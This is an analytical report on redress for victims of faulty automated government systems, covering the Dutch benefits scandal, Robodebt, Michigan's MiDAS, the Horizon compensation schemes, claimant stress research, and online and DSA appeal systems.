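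In March the ministry had called the 2027 target feasible, but warned that delays with objections or a rush of requests for individual calculation could endanger it. Even if the target is met, a bill sent to parliament in October would keep municipal support available until at least 2030, Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

The number of claimants might also grow. On 25 November the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. The judges found that the government could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would hurt the children, according to van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*. This interim judgment concerns a single family, but if other courts follow it, many children could claim damages in their own right. MPs asked the government about the case on 3 December (van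 Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### The dispute over 20,000 mistaken awards

NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents recognised as victims were not victims. Missing letters are a large part of the explanation. The benefits office used to send parents a standard request for information if a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or differed greatly from the parent's application, and a reminder if the parent did not answer. Years later, the staff who assessed victims believed that no complete record of these letters existed. If a parent said that no letter had come, the staff accepted this and treated the missing letter as grounds for recognising the parent as a victim.

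In the summer of 2024 officials learned that a database of letters and replies might exist after all. Government auditors examined it and found the entries consistent. Palmen (2026) told parliament that parents had responded to 87% of these letters on average between 2007 and 2018, and that there was no sign the office had lost replies on a large scale. So it is unlikely that huge numbers of parents never received a letter, or replied and were ignored.

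NRC's sources said that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that this slowed help for real victims. The ministry did not expressly deny the findings at first, and said only that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

In July Palmen went further and disputed the figure. She argued that the database does not fully record what happened to each parent. Staff did not always properly register papers that parents handed in at a counter, for instance. An ignored reply was also only one possible sign of unfair treatment, and a parent could qualify because the law had been too harsh or because of a wrong label. About 34,000 parents had received recognition for biased treatment in at least one year, but staff had not systematically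 recorded the reasons for each finding. Palmen refused to repeat the assessments because she considered doing so unworkable and likely to cause great unrest among parents.

Palmen is right that a record of a letter cannot settle an individual case, but the ministry could find out roughly how many awards were mistaken without reassessing everyone. If assessors re-examined a random 400 of the 34,000 cases, they could estimate the share to within about five percentage points. NRC's figure would amount to 59% of this group if all the mistaken awards were in it, and a sample of 400 would easily distinguish that from 10%. Several hundred parents would have to go over their history again, which is a real burden, though much smaller than that of a full review. The auditors looked up 130 recognised parents in the database, but the ministry had not asked them to judge whether the awards were right.

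If NRC is correct, the mistaken payments come to at least:

20,000 × €30,000 = €600 million

That is less than a tenth of what the operation had cost by the end of 2025, but about a third of the €1.7 billion that parents had received through the flat payment and full assessment. The government does not plan to reclaim the money, and the parents concerned can still apply for extra compensation.

A stricter rule would have saved money, but it would also have refused some real victims. Suppose it had kept out all 20,000 parents paid by mistake and wrongly refused 10% of the other 23,753 recognised parents. The state would have avoided €600 million in mistaken payments but turned away about 2,375 people it had already wronged, saving roughly €250,000 for each of them. If the rule had refused 30%, the saving would have been about €84,000 for each. The generous policy looks expensive at the 10%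 rate but is easy to defend at 30%, because each refused victim would have lost at least €30,000 and the chance of debt relief, and the government would again have called them liars.

Believing parents was reasonable when the letters seemed to be lost and few parents trusted the government. Ignoring the database is harder to justify now, because every mistaken recognition can add another claim to the queue for extra compensation. Palmen is considering whether to use the letters to limit mistaken payments in the later schemes. This would leave the €30,000 payment unchanged and concentrate the checks on claims that could be much larger. However, parents would again face the office's own records as evidence against them, so they would need to see those records and have a chance to respond.

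### How Australia refunded Robodebt without claims

The Australian government mostly did not have to assess individually who was a victim. Once it conceded that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt, it owed people whatever they had repaid on that basis, whether or not they had answered its letters. On 29 May 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million on 470,000 debts, which around 373,000 people had paid in full or in part. The payments began in July, eight months after officials stopped relying on averaging alone, and most of the money had gone out by the end of the year.

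The benefits agency, Services Australia, identified debts based wholly or partly on averaged income. Its ledgers showed how much each person had repaid, including any interest and recovery fees. It then reduced the debts to zero and paid the refunds into people's bank accounts, after asking those without current bank details on record to supply them. People did not have to prove a loss or find old payslips. The Federal Court's slightly higher final figures, A$751 million collected from 381,000 people, average about A$1,970 each.

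Some people probably got back more than the government owed them. For example, if the agency had overpaid someone by A$300, but averaging produced a debt of A$2,000 that the person repaid, a full refund would leave that person A$300 ahead. The government paid refunds without first calculating the correct debt in each case, and this caused far less argument than the Dutch awards. One reason may be that a refund only returns money a person has paid, whereas the Dutch €30,000 can be many times what a parent lost.

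An agency can give refunds without requiring claims when its files show whom the error affected and how much each person paid, and when the error alone makes the demand for payment invalid. The Dutch benefits office could not have met all of these conditions, because many parents qualified for compensation through how officials had treated them. But it must have known who had repaid a whole year's benefit. It could perhaps have returned that money first and assessed the other harm later. Some of the money would have gone to people who had never been entitled to the benefit, but parents would have had part of their money years earlier.

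### What Australia's refunds left out

Moynihan writes that some people took out loans, used up their credit cards or sold their cars to repay the debts. The agency seized tax refunds and sent remaining debts to private collectors. People suffered from stress and depression, and at least two suicides were linked to the scheme.

The first class action brought them little for any of this. The government agreed in November 2020 to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, and payments followed in 2022. Each person's share depended on how much they had paid and how long they had gone without the money, much like interest. Divided among the 381,000 people who had repaid something, A$112 million comes to less than A$300 each. Moynihan's figure of A$1.8 billion for the settlement consists almost entirely of refunds and cancelled debts, which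 did not compensate anyone for other losses.

In 2023 the Royal Commission on Robodebt published evidence that senior officials had known of serious doubts about whether the scheme was lawful. The claimants' lawyers used this evidence to challenge the first settlement and argue that officials had knowingly abused their powers. On 4 September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original amount. It also promised up to A$60 million to administer the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The Federal Court had to approve the agreement before anyone could be paid.

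Robodebt's victims and the British postmasters both settled before a public inquiry had established what officials knew. The Australians returned to court and obtained a much better offer, while the postmasters had to wait for the government to create a new scheme. People in a similar position could reasonably insist on the right to reopen an early settlement if an inquiry later finds deliberate wrongdoing.

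The Royal Commission had advised against a compensation scheme for individual losses. The harm varied so much that officials would have had to examine each case, and the commissioner thought the money would be better spent on raising benefits. Raising benefits would avoid the long queues of the Dutch operation, but it would not help the many victims who had left the benefit system before the debt notices arrived.

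### Michigan's fraud software

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' records. The software sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. Anyone who didn't answer within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

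The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. After a federal lawsuit, it reviewed its old findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong, so their involvement was a poor safeguard. The difference between the two rates does not show how much staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

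By 2017 the agency had refunded about US$21 million. As in Australia, it could find the wrong decisions in its own files and return the money without waiting for people to apply. But some of the people it had accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and the refunds did not cover those losses. A group of them had sued in 2015, and the state argued for years that they had no right to damages. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that they could seek compensation for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state settled a few months later for US$20 million.

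## What claimants report about delay and re-traumatisation

Automatic refunds return what people paid, but anyone who also lost a home, a business or their health has to claim for those losses. Many claimants describe claiming as a second injury. Re-traumatisation is renewed psychological harm caused by claiming, for example by having to relive and prove the original wrong.

In 2026 the Committee of Public Accounts surveyed people with experience of British government compensation schemes. Of the 572 who replied, 76% had found claiming distressing or retraumatising, and 63% had found the overall process extremely difficult. The evidence they had to provide was unreasonable or too hard to obtain, according to 53%, and the same percentage said that nobody had regularly told them the timescale or the next steps.

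### How far to trust the surveys

The committee distributed its survey through organisations that represent or support victims, and most of the people who replied had applied to the Infected Blood scheme. A random sample of 572 claimants would probably have given a figure accurate to within about four percentage points, but the 76% from this survey could be further off. People who turn to such organisations may have had more trouble than other claimants. But the survey probably missed many people who gave up on claiming or were too ill to answer, and some of them may have fared worse. The true figure for all claimants could therefore be higher or lower than 76%, and the figure for Horizon claimants alone could be quite different.

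Roughly 435 survey respondents found claiming distressing or retraumatising, which is enough to take the problem seriously. When asked what one thing they would change, respondents mentioned delay most often. That question invites complaints, so the answers are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

A survey for the Horizon inquiry had a better sample. In July and August 2024 the polling company YouGov invited 3,476 applicants to the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, using the Post Office's full contact list, and 43% replied. According to YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024), 49% of respondents were dissatisfied with the scheme overall and 12% were satisfied. The dissatisfied share of everyone invited could range from about 20%, if no non-respondents were dissatisfied, to about 79%, if all of them were.

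Both extremes are unlikely, because the respondents resembled other applicants at least in how often they accepted offers. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry noted that claimants had accepted nearly 84% of the scheme's offers by the end of July 2024. Among survey respondents with an offer, 87% had accepted it in full and 5% in part.

Only 15% of the people who accepted an offer said they did so because they were satisfied with it, while 51% said they wanted the process to finish. A third said the process was too complex or burdensome, and a third needed the money (people could give several reasons). An operator that judged its offers by how many people accept them would therefore overestimate how satisfied people were.

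YouGov asked about satisfaction, not trauma, so its figures are not directly comparable with the committee's 76%. It also ran its survey just before postmasters could apply for the £75,000 fixed sum, and later claimants may have had an easier time.

### What claimants find painful

Some claimants suffer from having to tell their story repeatedly. One person in their seventies told the committee that staff would not use the account they already had. The claimant had to recall the events again, then keep the details in mind for months in case of further questions. The claimant's night terrors, which medical treatment had suppressed, came back. Delay makes this harm worse because claimants cannot stop thinking about the events while they may still face questions.

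Others resent having to prove what the state already knows. Respondents to the committee's survey said that public bodies held the records they needed, or had destroyed them. One asked why the government could not get claimants' consent and collect the documents itself. Richard Moorhead, a law professor who studies the Horizon scandal, told ITV News that postmasters had to "re-prove" that things went wrong and that they had been harmed, according to STV News' *Horizon scandal*. Moorhead and three colleagues interviewed 26 former postmasters and nine relatives. Slow, adversarial procedures had often harmed them again, according to the University of Exeter's *Post Office victims/survivors and families have experienced deep trauma*. Interviews like these can show how a procedure hurts people, but they cannot show what share of claimants it hurts.

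Silence is a separate problem from delay, since a long wait is easier to bear if people know how long it will be. One respondent had been given at least six deadlines for a decision, all of which had passed. Without reliable information, people tend to assume the worst, and some claimants in both Moorhead's study and the committee's survey suspected that the authorities were waiting for them to die. Neither study offers evidence of such a plan, but the fear of dying before receiving full redress is realistic. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a significant percentage of the postmasters who had died since it began had not received full redress.

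Claimants also object to being suspected of fraud, which is especially painful for people whom the state has already falsely accused. Jo Hamilton, a wrongly convicted postmistress, told MPs that claiming was "almost like you are a criminal all over again" (Hyde 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*). Windrush claimants had struggled to prove their right to live in Britain, and the compensation scheme at first made them prove their losses beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. In a 2024 report for King's College London comparing compensation schemes, Elly Nowell and Shaila Pal found signs that caseworkers still demanded too much proof after the official standard was lowered. They quote a claimant who became ill from the stress and gave up for two years, and a parliamentary committee that concluded in 2021 that for some people claiming had become "a source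 of further trauma rather than redress".

Many people do not want the body that harmed them to judge their claim. Windrush claimants had to apply to the Home Office, which also carried out the first review of its own decisions. Dutch parents likewise depended on the benefits office that had wronged them to recognise them as victims. For their remaining losses, most later preferred to go through a foundation, even though that route was slower.

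But the experience of Lambeth, a London borough, suggests that a body responsible for harm can run a less hostile scheme than the Home Office did. The council and its solicitors made the first decisions on claims about the council's own children's homes. Nowell and Pal found that 79% of applications had succeeded, compared with 22% for Windrush, and that Lambeth's assessors gave proper weight to what victims told them. Lambeth also had a shorter form (10 pages, compared with 44 for Windrush), simpler eligibility rules and an independent appeal panel, so the gap in success rates does not show how much the assessors' approach mattered.

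Complaints about delay and re-traumatisation are hard to separate in practice. When a caseworker asks for a missing bank statement, a postmaster whom the Post Office once called a thief may take the request as a new accusation, even though the caseworker may be trying to increase the award.

### Stressful claims and later health

Testimony cannot show whether a stressful claim does lasting damage, because nobody knows how the same person would have felt without the claim. Researchers have studied this by following people who claimed compensation for injuries, mostly from road accidents.

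*Compensation Seeking and Disability After Injury* (O'Donnell, Grant and colleagues, 2015) followed a random sample of patients from four Australian trauma hospitals. The researchers interviewed 1,048 people in hospital, then tried to reach them again after three months and after six years. They reached 616 at six years, of whom 332 had claimed compensation. These claimants rated seven parts of the claims process from 0 (not stressful) to 5 (extremely stressful).

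Thirty-seven per cent of the claimants gave every part of the process a stress rating of zero. Understanding what to do had the highest average rating, 1.5, followed by delay at 1.4. Getting the organisation to listen averaged 1.0, but its rating was strongly associated with overall stress. Relatively few people may have felt unheard, but those who did tended to find the rest of the process stressful too.

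In an earlier analysis of the same patients, claimants who reported high stress scored 6.94 points higher on a disability scale than other claimants, a large gap given that the average score was 8.1. Adjusting for vulnerability to stress weakened the link between stress and health, but most of it remained.

O'Donnell and colleagues then estimated how early symptoms, claims stress and disability were related. They measured each link with a standardised coefficient, β, which is the expected change in one quantity, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. After adjusting for the injury, earlier disability and early psychological symptoms, β between claims stress and disability was 0.35. The disability scores had a standard deviation of 9.7, so a rise of one standard deviation in claims stress corresponded to a disability score roughly 3.4 points higher.

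Symptoms of depression three months after the injury also predicted claims stress, with a β of 0.39. Multiplying the two links gives the estimated effect of early depression on disability that passes through the claim:

0.39 × 0.35 ≈ 0.14

The equivalent figure for post-traumatic stress was 0.10. These are modest effects, and they are effects at all only if each link is causal.

### Whether poor health makes claiming harder

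The first link, from early symptoms to a stressful claim, is fairly convincing. The researchers measured symptoms at three months, when 76% of the claimants had not yet started a claim, so for most of them the claim cannot have caused the symptoms. Poor concentration could make forms harder to complete, and intrusive memories could make a medical examination more upsetting.

The link between claims stress and disability is weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers measured both at the six-year interview. Someone in pain may remember the process as worse than it was. A person who recovers badly may also need more medical assessments and have a longer dispute over money, in which case disability would be causing the stress. Adjusting for the original injury cannot rule this out, since two people with the same broken leg can heal differently. O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge that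 their stress measure may reflect reporting bias.

A larger study supports this caution. *Effects of seeking compensation on the psychological health and recovery* (2020) compared 709 people who claimed after a traffic injury with 1,310 who did not, over 12 months. The claimants started with worse injuries and poorer mental health. After adjustment, claiming was still associated with worse daily functioning and more post-traumatic stress, but not with depression. The link with psychological distress disappeared once the researchers also accounted for how well people were functioning at the time. They concluded that seeking compensation is "not necessarily harmful to psychological health".

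That conclusion does not show that badly run schemes are harmless. The study compared claimants with non-claimants on average, which could mask a minority who found claiming very stressful. If claiming makes people function worse, and this distresses them, adjusting for functioning would also remove some of the harm from the estimate.

*The association between seeking financial compensation and injury recovery*, another study of traffic injuries, found that claimants recovered less well than non-claimants, although the two groups had been in similar health before the injury. But many of the differences may have had little clinical importance, according to the study.

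Some researchers offer another explanation, secondary gain, in which claimants have a financial reason not to get better until their claim ends. *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems* explains the rival theory, secondary victimisation, in which the claims process itself harms people. *Wellbeing After Finalization of a Workers' Compensation Claim*, a review of research on injured workers, cites one study in which people with settled claims had better mental health than people with open ones. This finding fits both theories, and it could also mean healthier people settle sooner.

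People in poor mental health probably find claiming more stressful, and it is plausible but unproven that the stress slows their recovery. The first finding alone matters a great deal for Horizon. The University of Exeter's *Post Office Scandal victims suffering from PTSD and depression, study shows* reports that, in a survey of 101 victims, 67% had clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 60% of depression, whether or not they had received compensation. Among O'Donnell's claimants, 6.9% had post-traumatic stress disorder at three months. The two studies used different measures, and the Horizon victims surveyed may not be typical, but many postmasters were clearly ill enough to find an ordinary claims process hard. Road accident victims also rarely have to claim from an organisation that accused them of a crime, so the injury studies may understate the stress of a scheme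 like Horizon's.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The Windrush Commissioner, Clive Foster, told the Committee of Public Accounts that schemes should follow trauma-informed principles. Under these principles, designers assume that many claimants are traumatised and remove from the process whatever is likely to hurt them again. Most of the proposed changes are sensible, but the evidence for them is mainly claimants' requests and officials' impressions. Neither the committee nor YouGov measured distress before and after a change in procedure.

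Assigning each claimant one caseworker should reduce how often they have to retell their story. The Home Office credits this approach, together with better staffing, for faster Windrush decisions. Yet representatives of Windrush and Infected Blood claimants, who each have a single point of contact, wanted clearer information about how long claims would take. Among the 151 Shortfall applicants who had heard from a case assessor, 46% were dissatisfied with the contact and 25% were satisfied. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reflective listening, in which case managers repeat back what they have understood.

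If the state gathers the records, claimants have less to prove and may not have to relive as much. They would still need to see and correct the records, especially postmasters, whose troubles began with false records. It may be kinder to require less proof in the first place. New Law Journal's *Hope on the Post Office IT Horizon?* (2026) reports that the planned scheme for postmasters' relatives does this. Applicants have to show that the postmaster suffered a prosecution, bankruptcy or similar event, but do not need medical evidence from the time.

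Interim payments help people who need money before their claim ends. Tracey Merritt, a former postmistress with post-traumatic stress disorder, told ITV News that she would have to pay for treatment out of compensation she had not yet received. In response to such complaints, the government said claimants can include the cost of therapy in their claims, but this does not help someone who cannot pay for it first. Claimants may also have to make another application to get an interim payment. In the 2024 survey, 34% of Shortfall applicants had not applied for one because they did not know they could. Of those who had applied or intended to, 48% were dissatisfied with the process. Operators could avoid the extra application by paying automatically as soon as they confirm eligibility.

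Claimants asked for progress updates even when there was no news, so that they would not feel forgotten, and these updates take little effort to send. A bad estimate may do more harm than none, as in the case of the respondent with six missed deadlines. One respondent suggested basing estimates on the current rate of processing, and the operator could revise them whenever that rate changed.

The evidence on legal advice is harder to interpret. Of the Shortfall applicants who took advice while applying, 65% were satisfied with it. But YouGov (2025) found that 77% of people who had received advice at any stage were dissatisfied with their offer, compared with 56% of those who had not. They were also less happy with how long the process took. People who took advice tended to have larger claims, which may explain much of the difference. Lawyers may also have told them that the offer was too low,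 which would have left them better informed as well as less satisfied. The Home Office says it left funded legal advice out of the Windrush scheme to avoid confrontation and re-traumatisation. This is a weak reason to deny advice to people who face a 44-page form, and simplifying the scheme would be a better way to avoid confrontation.

Schemes could test these remedies without withholding help from anyone for long. If an operator cannot give every claimant a single caseworker at once, it could assign caseworkers in random order among people with equally urgent claims. It could then use questionnaires before and after the first assignments to compare changes in distress between those who have a caseworker and those still waiting. The questionnaires should be short and optional, since a long one about trauma could itself cause distress.

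### What software could take over

Software could do much of the routine work behind these remedies, but each also has a part that depends on a person:

| Remedy | What software could do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | Keep a shared file so that staff do not repeat questions | Listen, and notice when someone needs a break |
| State gathers records | Search databases with the claimant's consent | Look for paper files and judge what a gap means |
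| Interim payments | Pay once eligibility is confirmed | Resolve doubts about eligibility |
| Progress updates | Show the stage of a claim and the likely wait | Explain setbacks and contact people who are offline |
| Funded advice | Explain rules and list missing documents | Advise on whether to accept an offer |

The strongest case for software is in preventing distress that isn't caused by unsympathetic staff, such as the distress of being asked for the same document twice. An online tracker could also spare claimants having to chase staff for news, and both the Home Office and the business department have considered one. The Ministry of Defence opened its scheme for LGBT veterans before its tracking system was ready, so that it could pay the most urgent claims sooner. Veterans then did not get the regular updates they had been promised.

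Software is a poorer substitute for a person when claimants want someone to acknowledge what happened to them. Several respondents complained of feeling like just a reference number, and a more efficient system could easily make that worse. The Restorative Justice Council's *Rebuilding Trust* (2025) describes recruiting and training eight experienced practitioners to lead listening sessions for the Horizon restorative justice project. The value of these sessions probably depends on a person having chosen to listen, although claimants might find it easier to tell a painful story to a machine first.

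Some people will not want to use software. The Cabinet Office told the committee that an app would not suit very ill claimants. The business department said that people claiming over Capture, a Post Office program that preceded Horizon, preferred letters.

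## Online dispute resolution and platform appeals

In online dispute resolution, software does much of the routine work that claims staff would otherwise do. The best-known system is that of the marketplace eBay, which in March 1999 added a link to a trial dispute service that received about 200 disputes in two weeks. The service's founder, Ethan Katsh, recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's interview *The Evolution of ODR* that nobody had handled so many online before. Rule (2013) describes building eBay's dispute systems from scratch. Colin Rule, who directed them from 2003 to 2011, later put the number of disputes at more than 60 million a year. That was more than the entire US civil court system handled, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*.

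### How eBay settled small disputes

Suppose a buyer pays $80 for a camera that never arrives. The dispute would go roughly like this:

1. The site asks what went wrong, for example whether the item is missing or differs from its description, and explains what the buyer can ask for.
2. The buyer picks a remedy, such as a refund or a replacement. The seller can accept, propose something else or supply a tracking number. Software passes on the messages and sets deadlines.
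3. If they cannot agree, a neutral person may help them negotiate.
4. If that fails too, someone decides the dispute. In Rule's slides, which the US National Archives keeps online, this last stage is a binding decision by a neutral who has heard both sides.

The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* that 90% of the 60 million disputes involved no human, presumably apart from the buyer and seller. If staff spent ten minutes on each dispute, a figure invented for illustration, the other six million would occupy about 670 people for a year, and all 60 million would occupy about 6,700.

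eBay could automate so much because most disputes raised the same few questions about purchases typically worth less than $100. It already held the listing, the messages and the payment record, so the buyer did not have to prove that a sale had taken place. It also controlled the payment. For much of this period eBay owned the payment company PayPal, which could freeze a seller's money and refund the buyer. A seller who ignored a complaint therefore risked losing it.

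eBay had a strong reason to make its dispute system work. Rule, in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, puts the company's sales at more than $80 billion a year, and buyers who felt cheated might have stopped buying. But a large caseload does not show that the outcomes were fair. eBay wrote the rules, and sellers who disliked a decision had few other marketplaces of that size.

A scheme for victims of a faulty government system could copy the guided questions fairly easily. Losses like those that Robodebt's refunds left out would be harder to handle with them, because they have no equivalent of a tracking number. Pew also points out that online shoppers can at least use a website, whereas courts have to serve people who are uncomfortable with technology.

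### A public tribunal and a failed EU platform

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body in Canada, follows much the same steps. It decides disputes such as small money claims and quarrels between owners in shared buildings. People start with an online questionnaire that explains their legal position, and can then apply, negotiate and get help from tribunal staff. If they still disagree, a tribunal member usually decides from written evidence, and colleagues review the decision before it becomes final. According to Wikipedia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the losing party can ask the province's Supreme Court to review the decision, and the winner can enforce an order for money there.

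Users seem to like the tribunal, though the evidence is thin. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) reported in August 2026 that satisfaction "remains strong in most areas", based on 28 responses. Even if those 28 were a random sample and 80% of them were satisfied, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Respondents praised being able to take part from home. They also praised the telephone support, which suggests that some valued a person's help in an online process.

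The Civil Resolution Tribunal still has queues, even though its process is online. In its May and August 2026 survey posts, it said it was dealing with a high volume of claims and trying to improve timeliness. Every contested case still needs a tribunal member's time, and the *CRT Annual Report 2024/2025* notes that the provincial government decides how much money the tribunal gets. A tribunal that has to apply the law and give reasons cannot save nearly as much labour as eBay, which could settle most disputes by refunding someone under a standard policy.

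From 2016, consumers could use the EU's Online Dispute Resolution platform to complain about online purchases anywhere in the EU. The platform forwarded each complaint to the trader, and an approved dispute body could take the case only if both sides agreed. The platform lacked eBay's control of payments and the tribunal's legal powers, so most traders could ignore a complaint without losing anything.

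The platform attracted millions of visits a year, but dispute bodies resolved only about 200 cases a year through it, according to the law firm CMS's *The ODR platform is closing*. Bird & Bird's *The End of the European Online Dispute Resolution Platform* instead describes the 200 as the 2% of complaints that received a positive reply from the trader. On those figures, consumers filed about 10,000 complaints a year, and most of them received no positive reply even though they had completed the form.

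The official reason for closing the European Union's online dispute resolution platform, according to a European Parliament summary, was that its performance did not justify the public and private costs. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July, the deadline for the Commission to delete all the case data. Deletion protected people's privacy, but it also means that nobody can study the files to learn why traders did not reply.

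A later directive required the Commission to provide a new digital tool by 20 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission digital alternative dispute resolution tool deadline reached*. Even with a better website, the old platform would have failed unless traders had also had a reason to respond.

### Appealing to the platform that made the decision

Social media companies make far more automated decisions than any benefits agency. In the last three months of 2025, TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide, and automated systems detected and removed 87% of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. A wrong removal usually harms someone less than a false debt does, but people whose accounts are suspended can lose income, contacts and photographs.

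The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. A platform that removes or restricts content must tell the user why. Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform for free, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. They can still go to court instead.

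Platforms had decided 165 million internal appeals by early 2026 and reversed their original decision in 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions (39.1%), according to Maynard's tally of their reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

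| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The DSA forbids platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means. In January 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked how the Commission enforces this rule (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). Human review of the 45.3 million complaints would keep about 1,000 people busy full time for six months at one minute per complaint, or 5,000 people at five minutes. Platforms can afford that, but they could also meet the rule formally by having staff approve the software's answer within seconds.

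In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made it hard for Facebook and Instagram users to explain their objections or supply evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The accounting firm KPMG found that content moderation duties, especially internal complaint handling, drew the most negative opinions in the 2024/25 audits of platforms.

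### Out-of-court bodies and the missing evidence

Few users take their dispute outside the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that users may be more likely to pursue stronger cases out of court, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. The out-of-court bodies' records suggest another explanation, that platforms often lose because they do not send the evidence.

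Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" for the user without judging the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Of these decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of all decisions, and 59% of the 2,907 in which staff could look at the content.

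| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decided after review of the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The system works worst for account suspensions, which matter a great deal to users. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, which may be true in some cases, because a company can spread its moderation records over several internal systems. An eBay seller who stayed silent could lose the payment, whereas a platform that does not supply the content loses the case but can keep the account closed, because out-of-court decisions are not binding. The DSA requires platforms only to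 engage with the bodies in good faith.

Compliance varies greatly between platforms. The Berlin body User Rights checks whether platforms end up treating content as it recommended. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok did so in nearly 90% of its cases and Meta in about 13%. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success, but the figures for Meta do not make it look successful.

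Appeals Centre Europe gets no consistent data on whether platforms comply with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes brought by three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The Commission announced in February 2026 that out-of-court bodies had overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases closed in the first half of 2025, "restoring content and accounts". That wording overstates the result, because a platform can lose a case without restoring anything.

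The law's designers had evidence for a different system from the one they adopted. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec used a laboratory game to imitate content moderation and found that outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate. In the game, the outcome was binding, and users paid a significant fee that the platform refunded if they won. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that the final law made decisions non-binding and user fees optional. Because users can choose among eleven bodies, any body that charges them will lose cases to the others. All eleven are now free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

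Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They run a working group for the platforms that have to pay, but a body does earn more by attracting more disputes. A small refundable fee might discourage weak complaints, though it would also deter people who are short of money or unsure of winning. It would not make platforms send the evidence. The loss of binding decisions seems the more serious departure from the experiment, because platforms have less reason to avoid rulings they can ignore.

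The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation. The study covers fees, compliance and the exchange of case information, but does not assess whether any platform broke the law.

### Why reversals do not measure errors

A 39.1% reversal rate does not mean that platforms get 39.1% of their decisions wrong. People appeal more readily when they think they are right, so appealed cases contain more errors than the rest. The reversal rate therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many mistakes the platform makes:

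reversal rate = appeals against wrong decisions ÷ all appeals

This holds if reviewers are always right. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts. On platform A, 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal. Platform B makes twice as many mistakes but hides its appeal button, so only 5% of such users appeal. On both platforms, 1% of the users whose posts broke the rules also appeal.

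| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 50,000 (5%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 36% |
| Mistakes never corrected | 40,000 | 95,000 |

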